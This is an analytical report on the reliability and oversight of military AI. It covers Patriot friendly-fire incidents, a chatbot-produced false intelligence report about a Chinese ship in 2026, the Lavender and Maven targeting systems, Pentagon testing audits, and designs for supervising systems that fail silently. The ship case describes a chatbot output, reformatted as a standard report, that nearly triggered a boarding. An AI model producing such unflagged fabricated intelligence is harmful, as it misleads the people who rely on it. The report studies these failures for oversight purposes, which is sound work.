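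A second safeguard should have protected the Tornado. Military aircraft carry identification friend or foe equipment, which answers a coded radio challenge to show that they are friendly. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance and found that this identification had worked poorly. The problem had already appeared in training exercises, and the board wrote that it "remains puzzled" that no one had made a robust fix.

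Operational tests had also revealed the risk of Patriot mistaking aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody corrected it or included it in the crews' training, according to the military analyst Paul Scharre, whom Ding cites. Pilots feared flying near Patriots because the radars so often locked on to them. If the Army had recorded and investigated each lock-on, it could have measured, before anyone died, how often Patriot misidentified friendly aircraft.

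The F/A-18 was lost because of a different problem, which arose when several Patriot radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft. Their pulses could create false tracks that looked like ballistic missiles. Correcting the criteria that led to the Tornado being shot down would not have removed these "ghost tracks". They were also harder to find than the fault in the criteria, because testing one radar on its own would never produce them.

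The crews were relatively inexperienced and relied too much on Patriot's automated outputs, a form of automation bias. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more involvement and control. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for the Army for more than 35 years, and his colleague Anna Mares traced the crews' apparent shortcomings to decisions made years earlier by designers, software engineers, testers, trainers and commanders. An Army project to study the operators' vigilance ended with a similar warning against blaming them too much.

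Both views are partly right, but more control would probably have helped only if the crews had also had better information. An operator free to overrule the computer would still have had little reason to do so with a minute to decide and an unreliable identification system. A direct line to someone who knew where friendly aircraft were flying would have let the crews check the computer's label.

The three incidents made up a quarter of Patriot's 12 engagements in the war, but that share does not measure how often Patriot misidentified the aircraft it detected. If 10,000 friendly flights had passed within its range, two fatal errors would mean that it shot down 0.02% of them. Because Iraq's air force stayed on the ground, almost any aircraft that Patriot labelled as a threat was bound to be friendly, however rarely it made that mistake. The share of engagements is itself a very rough estimate.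 With only 12 cases, the underlying share could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 57%.

### A false report about a Chinese ship, 2026

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN on 18 September, describes an intelligence report that circulated across the US military in the spring, during the war with Iran. According to that report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN relied on four anonymous sources, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

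The report came from an analyst at Special Operations Command. The analyst had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, which came from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and wrongly identified the cargo, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report and sent it out.

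The report reached officers in a format they were used to trusting, and nothing in the public accounts suggests that it carried a warning about how the analyst had produced it. According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the report more closely. They discovered that the analyst had used AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and the boarding did not go ahead. One source called the report "entirely false" and said that it had almost started a war.

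The second use of AI may have done as much damage as the first. An officer who saw a chatbot's answer in a chat window might have asked where it came from, but formatted as an intelligence report, the answer looked as though a trained analyst had weighed the evidence. Mixing public and secret material could also have made it seem that both kinds of source supported the same conclusion, when a single program had combined them.

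Someone could have caught the error much sooner by comparing the claim about the cargo with the manifest. That would have been easy if the report had linked each claim to the document behind it and stated which parts a chatbot had written. Intelligence experts told CNN that tools and safety standards vary across the government, which has no common standard for verifying what the tools produce.

The story is plausible but thinly sourced. According to Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*, CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The Pentagon and the special operations command in Hawaii did not respond to CNN's questions. Some retellings also go further than CNN's report. Engadget wrote that the military nearly attacked the ship, whereas CNN's sources described preparations to board it.

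The sources blame the chatbot but don't say what kind of mistake it made. It may have invented the components, or it may have found a real item on the manifest with both civilian and nuclear uses and drawn the wrong conclusion, as a person might. Intelligence agencies made mistakes like this long before chatbots. In 1993, the United States shadowed the Chinese freighter *Yinhe* for weeks, convinced that it was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, but an inspection found none. Determining whether AI has made such errors more common would require knowing how often analysts make them without it.

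### Lavender and the 10% claim

The most widely quoted error rate for a wartime targeting system is for Lavender, which the Israeli military reportedly used in Gaza. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call, two Israeli outlets, that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. His six sources, all unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, said the software learned the characteristics of known militants and rated other people in Gaza by how closely they matched.

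According to these officers, the military had checked several hundred of Lavender's selections by hand and found that about 10% were wrong. They said that reviewers often spent only about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The Israeli military denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently.

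Neither side has published the data, so the 10% remains an allegation. If it were correct and applied to all 37,000 people, about 3,700 would have been wrongly marked. A sample of 300 would leave a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points either way, so the true number could be from roughly 2,400 to 5,000. A larger uncertainty is what the checkers counted as correct. If they accepted any link to Hamas, the share of people whom an army could lawfully attack might have been much lower than 90%.

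The alleged review would have removed few of these errors, because a check of the target's sex catches only the cases in which the software has picked a woman. It misses a man wrongly picked because he shares a militant's name or has acquired his old phone, which are among the mistakes Abraham's sources described. At 20 seconds each, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours.

### Maven, Claude and the school at Minab

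The United States used AI in targeting on a larger scale against Iran in 2026. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Their main software was Palantir's Maven Smart System, which grew out of the image-recognition project and now combines more than 150 sources of data. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises earlier press reports that Maven included Anthropic's language model Claude, which suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Neither figure shows how many suggestions were correct, or how many of the suggested targets American forces hit.

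On that first day, 28 February, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The fullest account is *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg report published in the Los Angeles Times. It relies on unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation. Many other outlets have repeated the report but added little independent confirmation.

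Other evidence is independent of those officials. Commercial satellite images show that walls and separate entrances divided the school from the neighbouring military base by 2017, and a 2018 image shows a football pitch and play markings. Zee News reports in *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* that weapons analysts identified missile fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not possess. A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, and the White House dismissed the UN body behind the mission.

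According to the officials, the school became a target because its classification was out of date. The site had once been part of a military compound, and American records still listed it as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. An analyst had noticed changes there in 2019, but had logged them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Staff entered the old classification into Maven along with other potential targets, and the site became a recommended target for the first day. Work on target lists took minutes, compared with hours of staff time in earlier conflicts.

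The officials also said that some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that other people are responsible for the data in Maven and for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing shows its software caused the mistake. Both could be right. If nobody had asked for Maven to look for stale records, it could have worked as Palantir had agreed but lacked a check that some users expected. When Maven gave no warning about a record, those users would not have known whether it had found the record sound or never checked it.

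Since the strike, Palantir has added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it has caught some anomalies. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many errors the function misses. Staff who already expected too much of Maven may also now do even less checking themselves.

Human checks had weakened at the same time. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the teams that work to prevent civilian harm by about 90%, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. Nobody on these teams reviewed the school before the strike. A review would have included mapping civilian activity around the site, though it might not have saved the school. If comparing each target's record with a recent image takes half an hour, 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or about three working days for 20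 analysts. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, said there was no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence.

AI's role in the strike remains unsettled. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, says that humans make the final decisions about what to strike. A person working from the same records without AI could have chosen the same building. The Decoder's account does not connect Claude with the school in particular, so Claude's role there is unknown.

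The Pentagon's findings could answer some of these questions, but Hegseth's advisers have told staff not to expect publication before the 3 November elections, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). The findings were still unpublished on 23 October, when retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision in the strike, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

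### The case against the acquisition process

Ding argues that many causes of accidents lie years earlier, in how armed forces buy software. Investigations usually concentrate on the last few minutes before an accident. The Pentagon has traditionally used a "waterfall" process, in which officials fix the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the system, and its operators try it only near the end. By then, changing the basic design is slow and expensive. Ding expects this process to produce confusing displays, to leave weaknesses undiscovered because developers don't know how crews will use the system, and to leave known weaknesses unrepaired.

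His best example of a confusing display is the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system, which was also rule-based, correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending as if to attack. The display did not show whether an aircraft's altitude was rising or falling, so operators had to compare readings taken at different times. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on ships with earlier systems, had argued unsuccessfully in the 1970s for an indicator that would show this. He recalled that the Navy's review of the software requirements was one meeting of a few hours. The official investigation mentions the ship's captain more than 70 times but never mentions RCA.

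GAO's *Software Challenges in Mission-Critical DOD Systems* found similar weaknesses across defence programmes, which makes it less likely that Patriot and Aegis were unusual. Requirements were often unclear or changed during development, and some testers used inaccurate models or never tested the complete system.

Two older theories offer different explanations. According to normal accident theory, failures are inevitable in systems that are very complex and whose parts affect one another too quickly for people to intervene. The ghost tracks that led to the loss of the F/A-18 fit this theory well, as Ding accepts. According to research on high reliability organisations, experienced staff and a strong safety culture can prevent most accidents even with dangerous technology. Ding replies that the way a system is bought can make it needlessly complex and can leave even a well-trained crew without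 the information it needs.

Dhahran supports his argument less well than he suggests. He presents it as a disconnect between the Army's users and its contractors that a better organisational culture could not have prevented. Developers who had known that crews would run Patriot for days would probably have tested it for that long. But the Patriot office modified the software six times during the conflict and released a correction five days after receiving the Israeli data, which is fast. The last chance to prevent the deaths was to instruct crews to restart the system at stated intervals, and an organisation with better habits could well have done so.

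Four cases are also too few to show whether waterfall development raises the accident rate. Ding studied three accidents involving systems from waterfall projects and one success involving a system built in short cycles with constant feedback from users. If 95% of military systems came from waterfall projects and the process had no effect on safety, three accidents picked at random would still all involve waterfall systems about 86% of the time. The cases show convincingly how late feedback can contribute to an accident, but comparing accident rates would require data on the many waterfall systems that never had an accident.

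The success was the US Air Force's planning software for the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, built by its own software unit, Kessel Run. When the number of flights overwhelmed the program, the developers worked with its users and fixed the problem within 12 hours. This is good evidence that close contact between developers and users helps to repair failures that users can see. For less visible errors, such as the one in Patriot's clock, contact helps mainly if users also record how the system performs, as the Israeli units did and the American units did not. But frequent changes weaken the evidence from earlier tests.

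The acquisition argument may apply most strongly to AI products that armed forces buy ready-made. Soldiers have no part in the early design of a commercial chatbot, and its developers can't know everything that soldiers will ask of it. The same kind of disconnect arose with Maven, where Central Command's staff expected something different from what Palantir says it had agreed to provide. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts told Bloomberg that users often come to understand such tools in ways that differ from the contract's terms.

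### From cases to rates

One well-documented case is enough to prove that a system can fail in a particular way. The failure at Dhahran showed that a small clock error can disable an air defence battery, and the remedy is the same however often the error occurs. Case reports are much less useful for estimating how often systems fail, because the number of known failures depends on how often the systems are used and on the chance that somebody notices and publishes each failure.

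Suppose one system fails in 5% of 1,000 uses and another in 0.5% of 100,000 uses. The first produces 50 failures and the second 500. If one failure in 50 becomes public, newspapers will report one accident with the first system and ten with the second, although the second fails one-tenth as often per use.

The false report about the Chinese ship became news because officials checked it in time and somebody later told CNN. It is unknown how many other false reports went out that spring, but the command could estimate the number by drawing 300 of its AI-assisted reports at random and having analysts compare every claim with the underlying sources. If the analysts could be relied on to find serious errors and found none, the command would have good evidence that fewer than one in a hundred of its AI-assisted reports contained one. Checking the same number of reports written without AI would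 show whether the chatbot had made serious errors more common.

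## Audits and the dispute over how much reliability is enough

A military can count its AI systems' errors only if it has people, plans and records for doing so. GAO spent two years auditing whether the Pentagon has these, and published its report on 14 October 2026. It surveyed ten parts of the department, including the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force and Marine Corps, and asked each about one use of AI. The uses included automatic target recognition and AI agents.

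Six of the ten officials who answered said their offices had identified risks in operational use, and four said they had not. Seven said someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after fielding, and three did not know. Four said none of their project's requirements matched the department's tenets for responsible AI, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

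Identifying a risk may be a good sign, because an office has to look for risks to find them. Any learned model could fail in conditions its developers didn't sample, so the four offices that reported no risks may be more worrying than the six that reported some. The "don't know" answers on monitoring don't seem reassuring, although Alissa Czyz of GAO told NPR, in a story carried by KJZZ, that some of the projects were at an early stage. Monitoring requires logs and a way to establish the right answers, and both are easier to build in before fielding than to add afterwards.

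The Pentagon authorised ten posts for its Responsible AI Division in 2023 but had filled only three by February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. In April, 29 of the 64 actions in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were still incomplete. The council that coordinates this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials from four components said more collaboration could have eased problems they had in that period.

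Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog's summary of the audit, highlights two practical complaints. The Marine Corps said the department's responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems. The Air Force said suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data and algorithms. A tester who doesn't know which images a model learned from can't be sure that the test images are new to it.

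GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on the staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed to both but had done neither by 22 October, as GAO confirmed to NPR.

### What ten officials can show

GAO warns against generalising from the ten projects, which were not a random sample of the 378 uses of AI that the Pentagon had counted. Even if they had been, three "don't know" answers out of ten would leave a wide range: the share of all uses with that answer could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%, or about 25 to 247 uses. If the components put forward their best-run projects, the department as a whole could be doing much worse. Nobody outside the Pentagon could easily draw a better sample, because officials think the true number of uses is higher than 378, and GAO found in 2022 that the department's inventory left out classified work.

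The answers also describe plans, so GAO's counts contain no failure rates. An official who says that someone will monitor outputs might mean that analysts will check a random sample against ground truth, or only that a technician will get an alert if the server stops. The counts date from June to August 2025, so they don't reflect any changes from the department's January 2026 strategy.

Small surveys are most useful for showing that a problem exists. Officials have little reason to invent gaps in their own projects, so they are more credible when they admit a gap than when they deny one. A single project without a known monitoring plan shows that the department's guidance doesn't guarantee that every project will have such a plan.

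To audit reliability, auditors would need to ask different questions. They could pick 30 fielded systems at random and ask the office responsible for each one for the required failure rate, the test record of the version now in use, and the number of errors operators had found in the past three months. If none of the 30 offices could supply all three, the auditors could apply the zero-failure rule to offices and conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than one in ten could supply them.

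Comparable public audits from other countries are hard to find. Britain's Ministry of Defence published a report on its own work by its responsible AI senior officers in 2025, but this was not an independent audit.

### Testing policy and the test office

Two other GAO audits cover weapons in general. One of them, *Weapon Systems Testing* (December 2025), compared Pentagon test policies with the practices of companies that bring complex products to market quickly. Those companies involve testers early, test repeatedly during development, use digital models of the product and keep asking users for feedback. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the Pentagon's rules for software and urgent purchases included some of these practices, but its rules for the two routes that account for most weapons spending largely did not.

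Those practices matter for learned models because developers keep retraining them, and a single test near the end of development covers only one version. The Pentagon agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. The rejected recommendation concerned formal plans for continuing user input, which the Navy said its policy already covered. The audit examined policies and programme documents, so it can't show how often poor testing let a defect through.

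The other audit concerns the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), the office that oversees whether weapons work in realistic conditions before troops receive them. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut its staff and drop any work that the law did not require. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) gives the number of authorised civilian posts by area:

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
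|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives the usual total before the cut, 126 posts, of which 106 were filled. The table may omit posts in two directorates that the office abolished. One of them handled emerging technologies, which probably included AI.

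The number of programmes that DOT&E oversees fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. It had about two programmes per post when it had 126 posts (including administrative staff), nearly six when it had 30, and almost four now that it has 45. Staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, or programmes in fields they didn't know. They also lost access to test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract.

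Some of the removals from DOT&E's oversight list are harmless. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that programmes left the list because their testing had finished, they had merged or ended, or DOT&E decided they no longer needed its oversight. But the list included only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast-track route for fielding new equipment. DOT&E staff feared that the services could use that route to avoid tests the law otherwise requires.

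GAO found a risk that weapons would reach troops with "undocumented" shortfalls, but it did not confirm a case. That is only mildly reassuring, since DOT&E's own staff would normally have documented the shortfalls. Hegseth's memo projected savings of $300 million a year, and GAO accepts that the changes streamlined some processes. No one has shown how many more defects DOT&E would have caught at its earlier, larger size.

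Outsiders now have less material for judging reliability. In a letter of 12 August, published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), members of Congress complained that all of DOT&E's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by the end of July and that the Pentagon had not yet addressed any of GAO's 13 recommendations on testing. The signatories oppose the cuts, but they give page references to the audits.

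### The cost of waiting

Hegseth does not dispute that faster fielding brings risks. In November 2025 he said the Pentagon meant to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk", Military Times reported. The department's January 2026 strategy applies this idea to AI by letting officials waive test requirements and by setting a 30-day target for adopting new models. In a speech that month, Hegseth said the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". Imperfect alignment means that a system does not always do what people want.

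The argument for fielding a system before testing ends is strong because troops keep fighting during the tests. Suppose a new air defence aid would save ten lives a month if it is sound but lead to 30 more deaths a month if it has a serious defect, which six months of testing would reveal. Fielding it at once saves 60 lives over those six months if it is sound. If it is defective and crews notice and switch it off after one month, fielding it early leads to 30 more deaths. On average, fielding at once is then the better choice if the aid has more than a one in three chance of being sound.

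If nobody notices the defect for six months, the loss rises to 180 lives, and the aid needs a better than three in four chance of being sound. Hegseth's argument is therefore much stronger for a drone that visibly crashes than for software that mislabels vehicles.

A 30-day target can leave time for testing, at least for language models, though no one could test a new missile seeker in both winter and summer within 30 days. If all 378 uses relied on the same new language model, and testers wanted to support a reliability of 0.99 in each use, they would have to check about 113,000 outputs without finding a failure. At five minutes per output, this would occupy 59 people full-time for a month. The Pentagon could afford that, but the Responsible AI Division had a staff of three.

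Some specialists argue that testing does more to help military AI programs than to slow them. Owen Daniels, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Military Times that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI". In its 2022 plan, the Pentagon similarly argued that trustworthy systems would overcome hesitancy and so speed adoption. This is plausible when testers work alongside developers from the start, as GAO recommends, but less so when a finished system has to wait six months for a place on a test range.

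The department could test its claim by recording, for every waiver, which test it skipped and how much time it saved, then running the test after fielding. If these late tests seldom found serious defects, and troops had benefited from the earlier delivery, the waivers would have been justified. Counting successful deployments wouldn't be enough, because some defects would have gone unnoticed.

### Why former test directors want independent trials

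Congress created DOT&E in 1983, after M16 rifles had malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun had failed tests. Former test directors cite this history when they argue that untested systems fail in combat, where failure does the most harm. Robert Behler, who led the office from 2017 to 2021, has said he doesn't know how the Pentagon will now protect the taxpayer or, more importantly, the soldier at the front.

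The best argument for independent testing is that programme managers, contractors and commanders each have some reason to accept an easy trial. The manager wants the programme to continue, the contractor wants to sell, and the commander wants the new equipment. An independent tester gains nothing from a pass. Independence matters more for AI than it did for the M16, because a soldier knows when a rifle has jammed but may never learn that a recognition system has missed a vehicle.

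However, independent testing doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on the results. Operational tests had exposed Patriot's misidentifications before the deaths of 2003, but the Army did not act on them. Former officials also agree that the test process needs reform, and some see promise in the reorganisation because so many layers of testing already exist. If the services' own testers find nearly all the same defects as DOT&E, shrinking it may do little harm.

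That is a factual question, and DOT&E's past reports should help answer it. Researchers could list the serious defects found in operational testing for a sample of programmes, then count how many the developer's tests had already found and how many were fixed before fielding. A high number of defects that the developer's tests had missed would support the former directors. If most of the defects were already known but left unfixed, more testers would do less good than a rule that bars fielding until the defects are fixed. This research would be easier if the annual reports were still online.

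### Anthropic and fully autonomous weapons

Anthropic, which makes Claude, argued in 2026 that current models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person's approval. It did not object to all military use, since American forces reportedly used Claude within Maven to suggest targets in Iran.

The inconsistency that Rabanser and colleagues found in agents supports this view, as does the loss of calibration under changed conditions. A fully autonomous weapon has no human reviewer who might catch some of the resulting errors. A supplier that declares its product unfit for a use gives up business, so its warning deserves more weight than a sales claim.

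A warning that a system is "not reliable enough" has no exact meaning until someone names the task, the conditions and the acceptable failure rate. A weapon that attacks anything approaching a ship at missile speed in open sea has a much easier task than one that looks for fighters in a city. Anthropic's argument concerns the large general models that it and its competitors sell, so it has little bearing on the small recognition models that guide drones in Ukraine, which need their own tests.

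The Pentagon's answer is mainly about authority. According to GAO, the January strategy calls for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". On this view, a government that answers to voters and courts should decide how to use lawful weapons, and a supplier shouldn't be able to overrule it with a contract term. Reliability also supports the Pentagon's position, because if a company can withdraw permission for a task during a war, forces can't count on having the model when they need it, however accurate it is.

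The Pentagon and Anthropic disagree less about how the military uses AI now than about who decides how it will be used in the future. The Pentagon has said that its AI does not select or strike targets on its own, but in its doctrine it anticipates more autonomy. Both sides could therefore agree that today's models are unfit for a particular autonomous weapon and still disagree about whether Anthropic may forbid that use.

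The Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and the company challenged the designation in court. On 13 October 2026, it asked the full federal appeals court in Washington to rehear the case, according to Bot Mutiny. The court can decide whether the designation was lawful, but its ruling won't establish how reliable Anthropic's models are.

A test could settle the technical part of the dispute, but not who should have the final say over the model's use. The two sides would first agree on one task, its range of operating conditions and a maximum rate for each kind of error. An evaluator with no stake in the sale would then run the model on scenes that neither side had seen, including some designed by a team trying to deceive it. To support a reliability of 0.999, the model would have to complete 2,995 independent trials without a failure. A pass would undermine Anthropic's claim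 for that task and version, and a high failure rate would support it.

### Human error as the standard

Other supporters of military AI say that critics should compare it with people rather than with perfection. Armed forces misidentified and killed civilians long before AI, as the crew of the *Vincennes* did. If people misidentify 4% of targets and software misidentifies 2%, refusing to use the software because it makes mistakes would leave more civilians dead. Britain's rule that AI must be at least as reliable as the people or methods it replaces reflects the same reasoning.

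The principle is hard to fault, but it requires a fair measurement of both sides. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two error rates p₁ and p₂, with a 5% risk of seeing one that doesn't exist, testers need about

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

cases for each. With 4% and 2%, n is about 900. Testers could manage with fewer if people and software judged the same images and tended to find the same ones hard. The people would need the time and information they have in the field, because an analyst with an hour and three sources is a different benchmark from a crew with one minute.

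A total error rate leaves out important information about which errors a system makes and when it makes them. Software with a 2% error rate could kill more civilians than people with a 4% rate if it mostly mistook civilians for fighters while they mostly failed to spot enemies. A model that handles the same number of cases each day, and gets every case right for 49 days and every case wrong on the fiftieth, also has an error rate of 2%. An enemy who learned what caused the failures on the fiftieth day could try to cause them again.

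Speed also changes the comparison. A force that makes 1,000 strikes with 4% misidentification hits 40 wrong targets. If software halves the rate but lets the force make 4,000 strikes, it hits 80. Supporters can reply that faster strikes may end a war sooner and save lives overall. That may be true of some wars, but it is a claim about strategy that a low error rate per strike doesn't prove.

The comparison also depends on what would happen without the software. When more images arrive than analysts can examine, the alternative to mediocre recognition software is often no examination at all. Most proposals keep a person in charge of the final decision, so the relevant comparison is between people with the software and people without it. In Kahn's and Holbrook's experiments, some people changed their answers to follow bad advice, so a person using the software could do worse than the better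 of the two would alone.

A blind trial on cases with known answers could resolve much of this dispute. Some crews would work alone, others would use the software, and the software would also run by itself, all on the same realistic mix of cases. The evaluators would count civilians mistaken for enemies separately from missed enemies. They would also need figures from real operations, to check whether people do as badly in war as supporters of AI assume. Collecting those figures means investigating past strikes one by one, and the civilian harm teams that Hegseth cut would have been well placed to help.

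## Designing oversight for failures that give no sign

Armed forces usually promise that a person will supervise an AI system and step in if it goes wrong. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), the overseer must understand when action is needed and have enough control to take it, and catching errors depends partly on how detectable they are. A silent failure defeats this supervision because even an operator with the authority, time and means to stop the system has no reason to do so while the display looks normal.

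A better display may not help operators notice these failures. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires weapons to give operators "transparent feedback on system status". A target-recognition system can mistake a bus for a missile carrier and still meet this requirement by correctly showing that all its parts are working.

In *Known Unknowns*, a 2021 report for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, Arthur Holland Michel argued that some failures of autonomous military systems are inevitable yet cannot be anticipated. The data that reach a system in war can be incomplete, degraded or deliberately false in more ways than anyone could list. A force can therefore be sure that some combination of these problems will cause a failure without knowing which one. The laboratory evidence supports him on individual failures, but it also shows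 that testers can measure failure rates in conditions they can sample, so his argument does not justify skipping tests. It does imply that oversight has to limit the harm from failures nobody has thought of, with measures that work even if no one notices anything at the time.

### Limits before use

The simplest such measure is a limit on where a system may operate, for how long, against which targets, and how many times it may attack before a person authorises more. Suppose an armed drone meets four civilian vehicles per square kilometre per hour and mistakes 1% of them for missile carriers. The expected number of mistakes is

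area × hours × 4 × 0.01

A half-hour search of 10 square kilometres gives 0.2 mistakes on average, and a three-hour search of 100 square kilometres gives 12. If the drone may attack only three times before asking for permission, it can hit at most three wrong vehicles, even if smoke raises its error rate to 30%. Of these limits, only the cap on attacks bounds the damage when nobody knows the failure rate.

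Limits on target type are weaker because they usually depend on the software's own classification. A limit that permits attacks only on missile carriers won't protect a bus that the software has labelled a missile carrier. Limits based on something measured separately, such as position or speed, don't have this weakness.

These limits let some targets escape, such as a carrier that drives out of the permitted area. The directive allows for this in principle by requiring weapons to complete their engagements within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions or, if they can't, to break off or get more input from an operator.

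Staged fielding limits the number of units exposed to an undiscovered defect. A force gives the system to a few units first, checks its outputs closely, and releases it more widely only if the results are good. If a defect causes one failure in 100 uses, 300 uses in the first stage have a 95% chance of including at least one failure. But if the units notice only one failure in five, their chance of finding the defect falls to 45%. Staging therefore helps to find silent failures only if somebody checks outputs that look fine. It also delays the system for everyone else, and if the first units all operate in the same environment, such as a desert, they may miss defects that appear only in other conditions.

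Test results can also have an expiry date. After that date, or after any change to the model, sensor, theatre or task, the old results no longer justify using the system, and it needs a new test. The date is necessary because some changes are not recorded. The recogniser described earlier, which lost 2.75 points of accuracy a week as snow spread, would be more than 5 points worse after two weeks even if its software and aircraft stayed the same.

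In their review of test practices, Richard and colleagues recommend expiry conditions for agents, because an agent's stored memory can change its behaviour without a new version. They want a named owner for the uncertainty that testing cannot remove, and they say officials must keep revisiting the decision to field an agent for as long as it is in service. They borrow these ideas from fields such as aviation, medicine and nuclear energy. Those are reasonable sources, but nobody has published a trial showing how many failures expiry dates would prevent in a military headquarters. The amount of testing required is easier to estimate. A system with a claimed reliability of 0.99 and a three-month expiry date needs at least 299 fresh trials every three months.

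### Checks while the system runs

A run-time check compares current conditions with those in which the system was tested. It can use facts that the model does not produce, such as the hours since the last restart, the radar's angle, the temperature, the location and the software version. When any of these falls outside the tested range, the system withholds its output or marks it as untested. For example, Shaya's radar network averaged only 39% accuracy when the nearest training angle was 30 degrees away, and a few lines of ordinary code could have withheld its labels at such angles.

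Such checks are cheap and easy to test. But they can't detect a condition that nobody thought to measure, such as a new paint scheme, and a crew under attack may well override them. They also make the system unavailable more often, and if a force sets the ranges too narrowly, the system won't work in bad weather.

Confirmation from an independent source catches failures under conditions that nobody listed, because it doesn't depend on why the first source was wrong. In the earlier example of a city where one vehicle in a thousand is a missile carrier, the recogniser produced 98 correct alerts and 999 false ones. Suppose a second source, such as a radio intercept, confirms 80% of real carriers and wrongly confirms 5% of other vehicles. If its errors are independent of the recogniser's, 78 correct alerts and 50 false ones remain, and the share of alerts that are correct rises from 9% to 61%.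 However, the force no longer acts on 20 real carriers that the recogniser detected, and the second look takes time and equipment.

Nearly all of this benefit depends on the second source being independent of the first. If it draws on the same imagery and repeats half of the recogniser's false alerts, about 500 false alerts remain and 14% of the confirmed alerts are correct. For the school at Minab, a recent photograph would have been an independent source, but another officer reading the same outdated database would not.

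Labels showing which passages a model wrote, and which documents each claim rests on, help readers decide what needs confirming. The closest current Pentagon rules cover software. Guidance that took effect on 8 September treats AI-written code as unverified input and requires a person to review and approve AI changes to functions critical for safety or security, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Teams must also record which models, versions and significant datasets they used. An equivalent rule for intelligence reports would be easy to write, but it would be harder to keep the labels attached when an officer copies one paragraph into a briefing.

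It is uncertain whether labels would make readers more accurate. The Israeli experiments suggest that soldiers treat a recommendation differently when they know it came from software, but the soldiers may distrust good and bad recommendations alike. Labels also become less useful as they become more common. If chatbots help to write nine reports out of ten, a reader who checks every labelled report has to check nearly everything. Links from each claim to its source would still help, because they make each check shorter.

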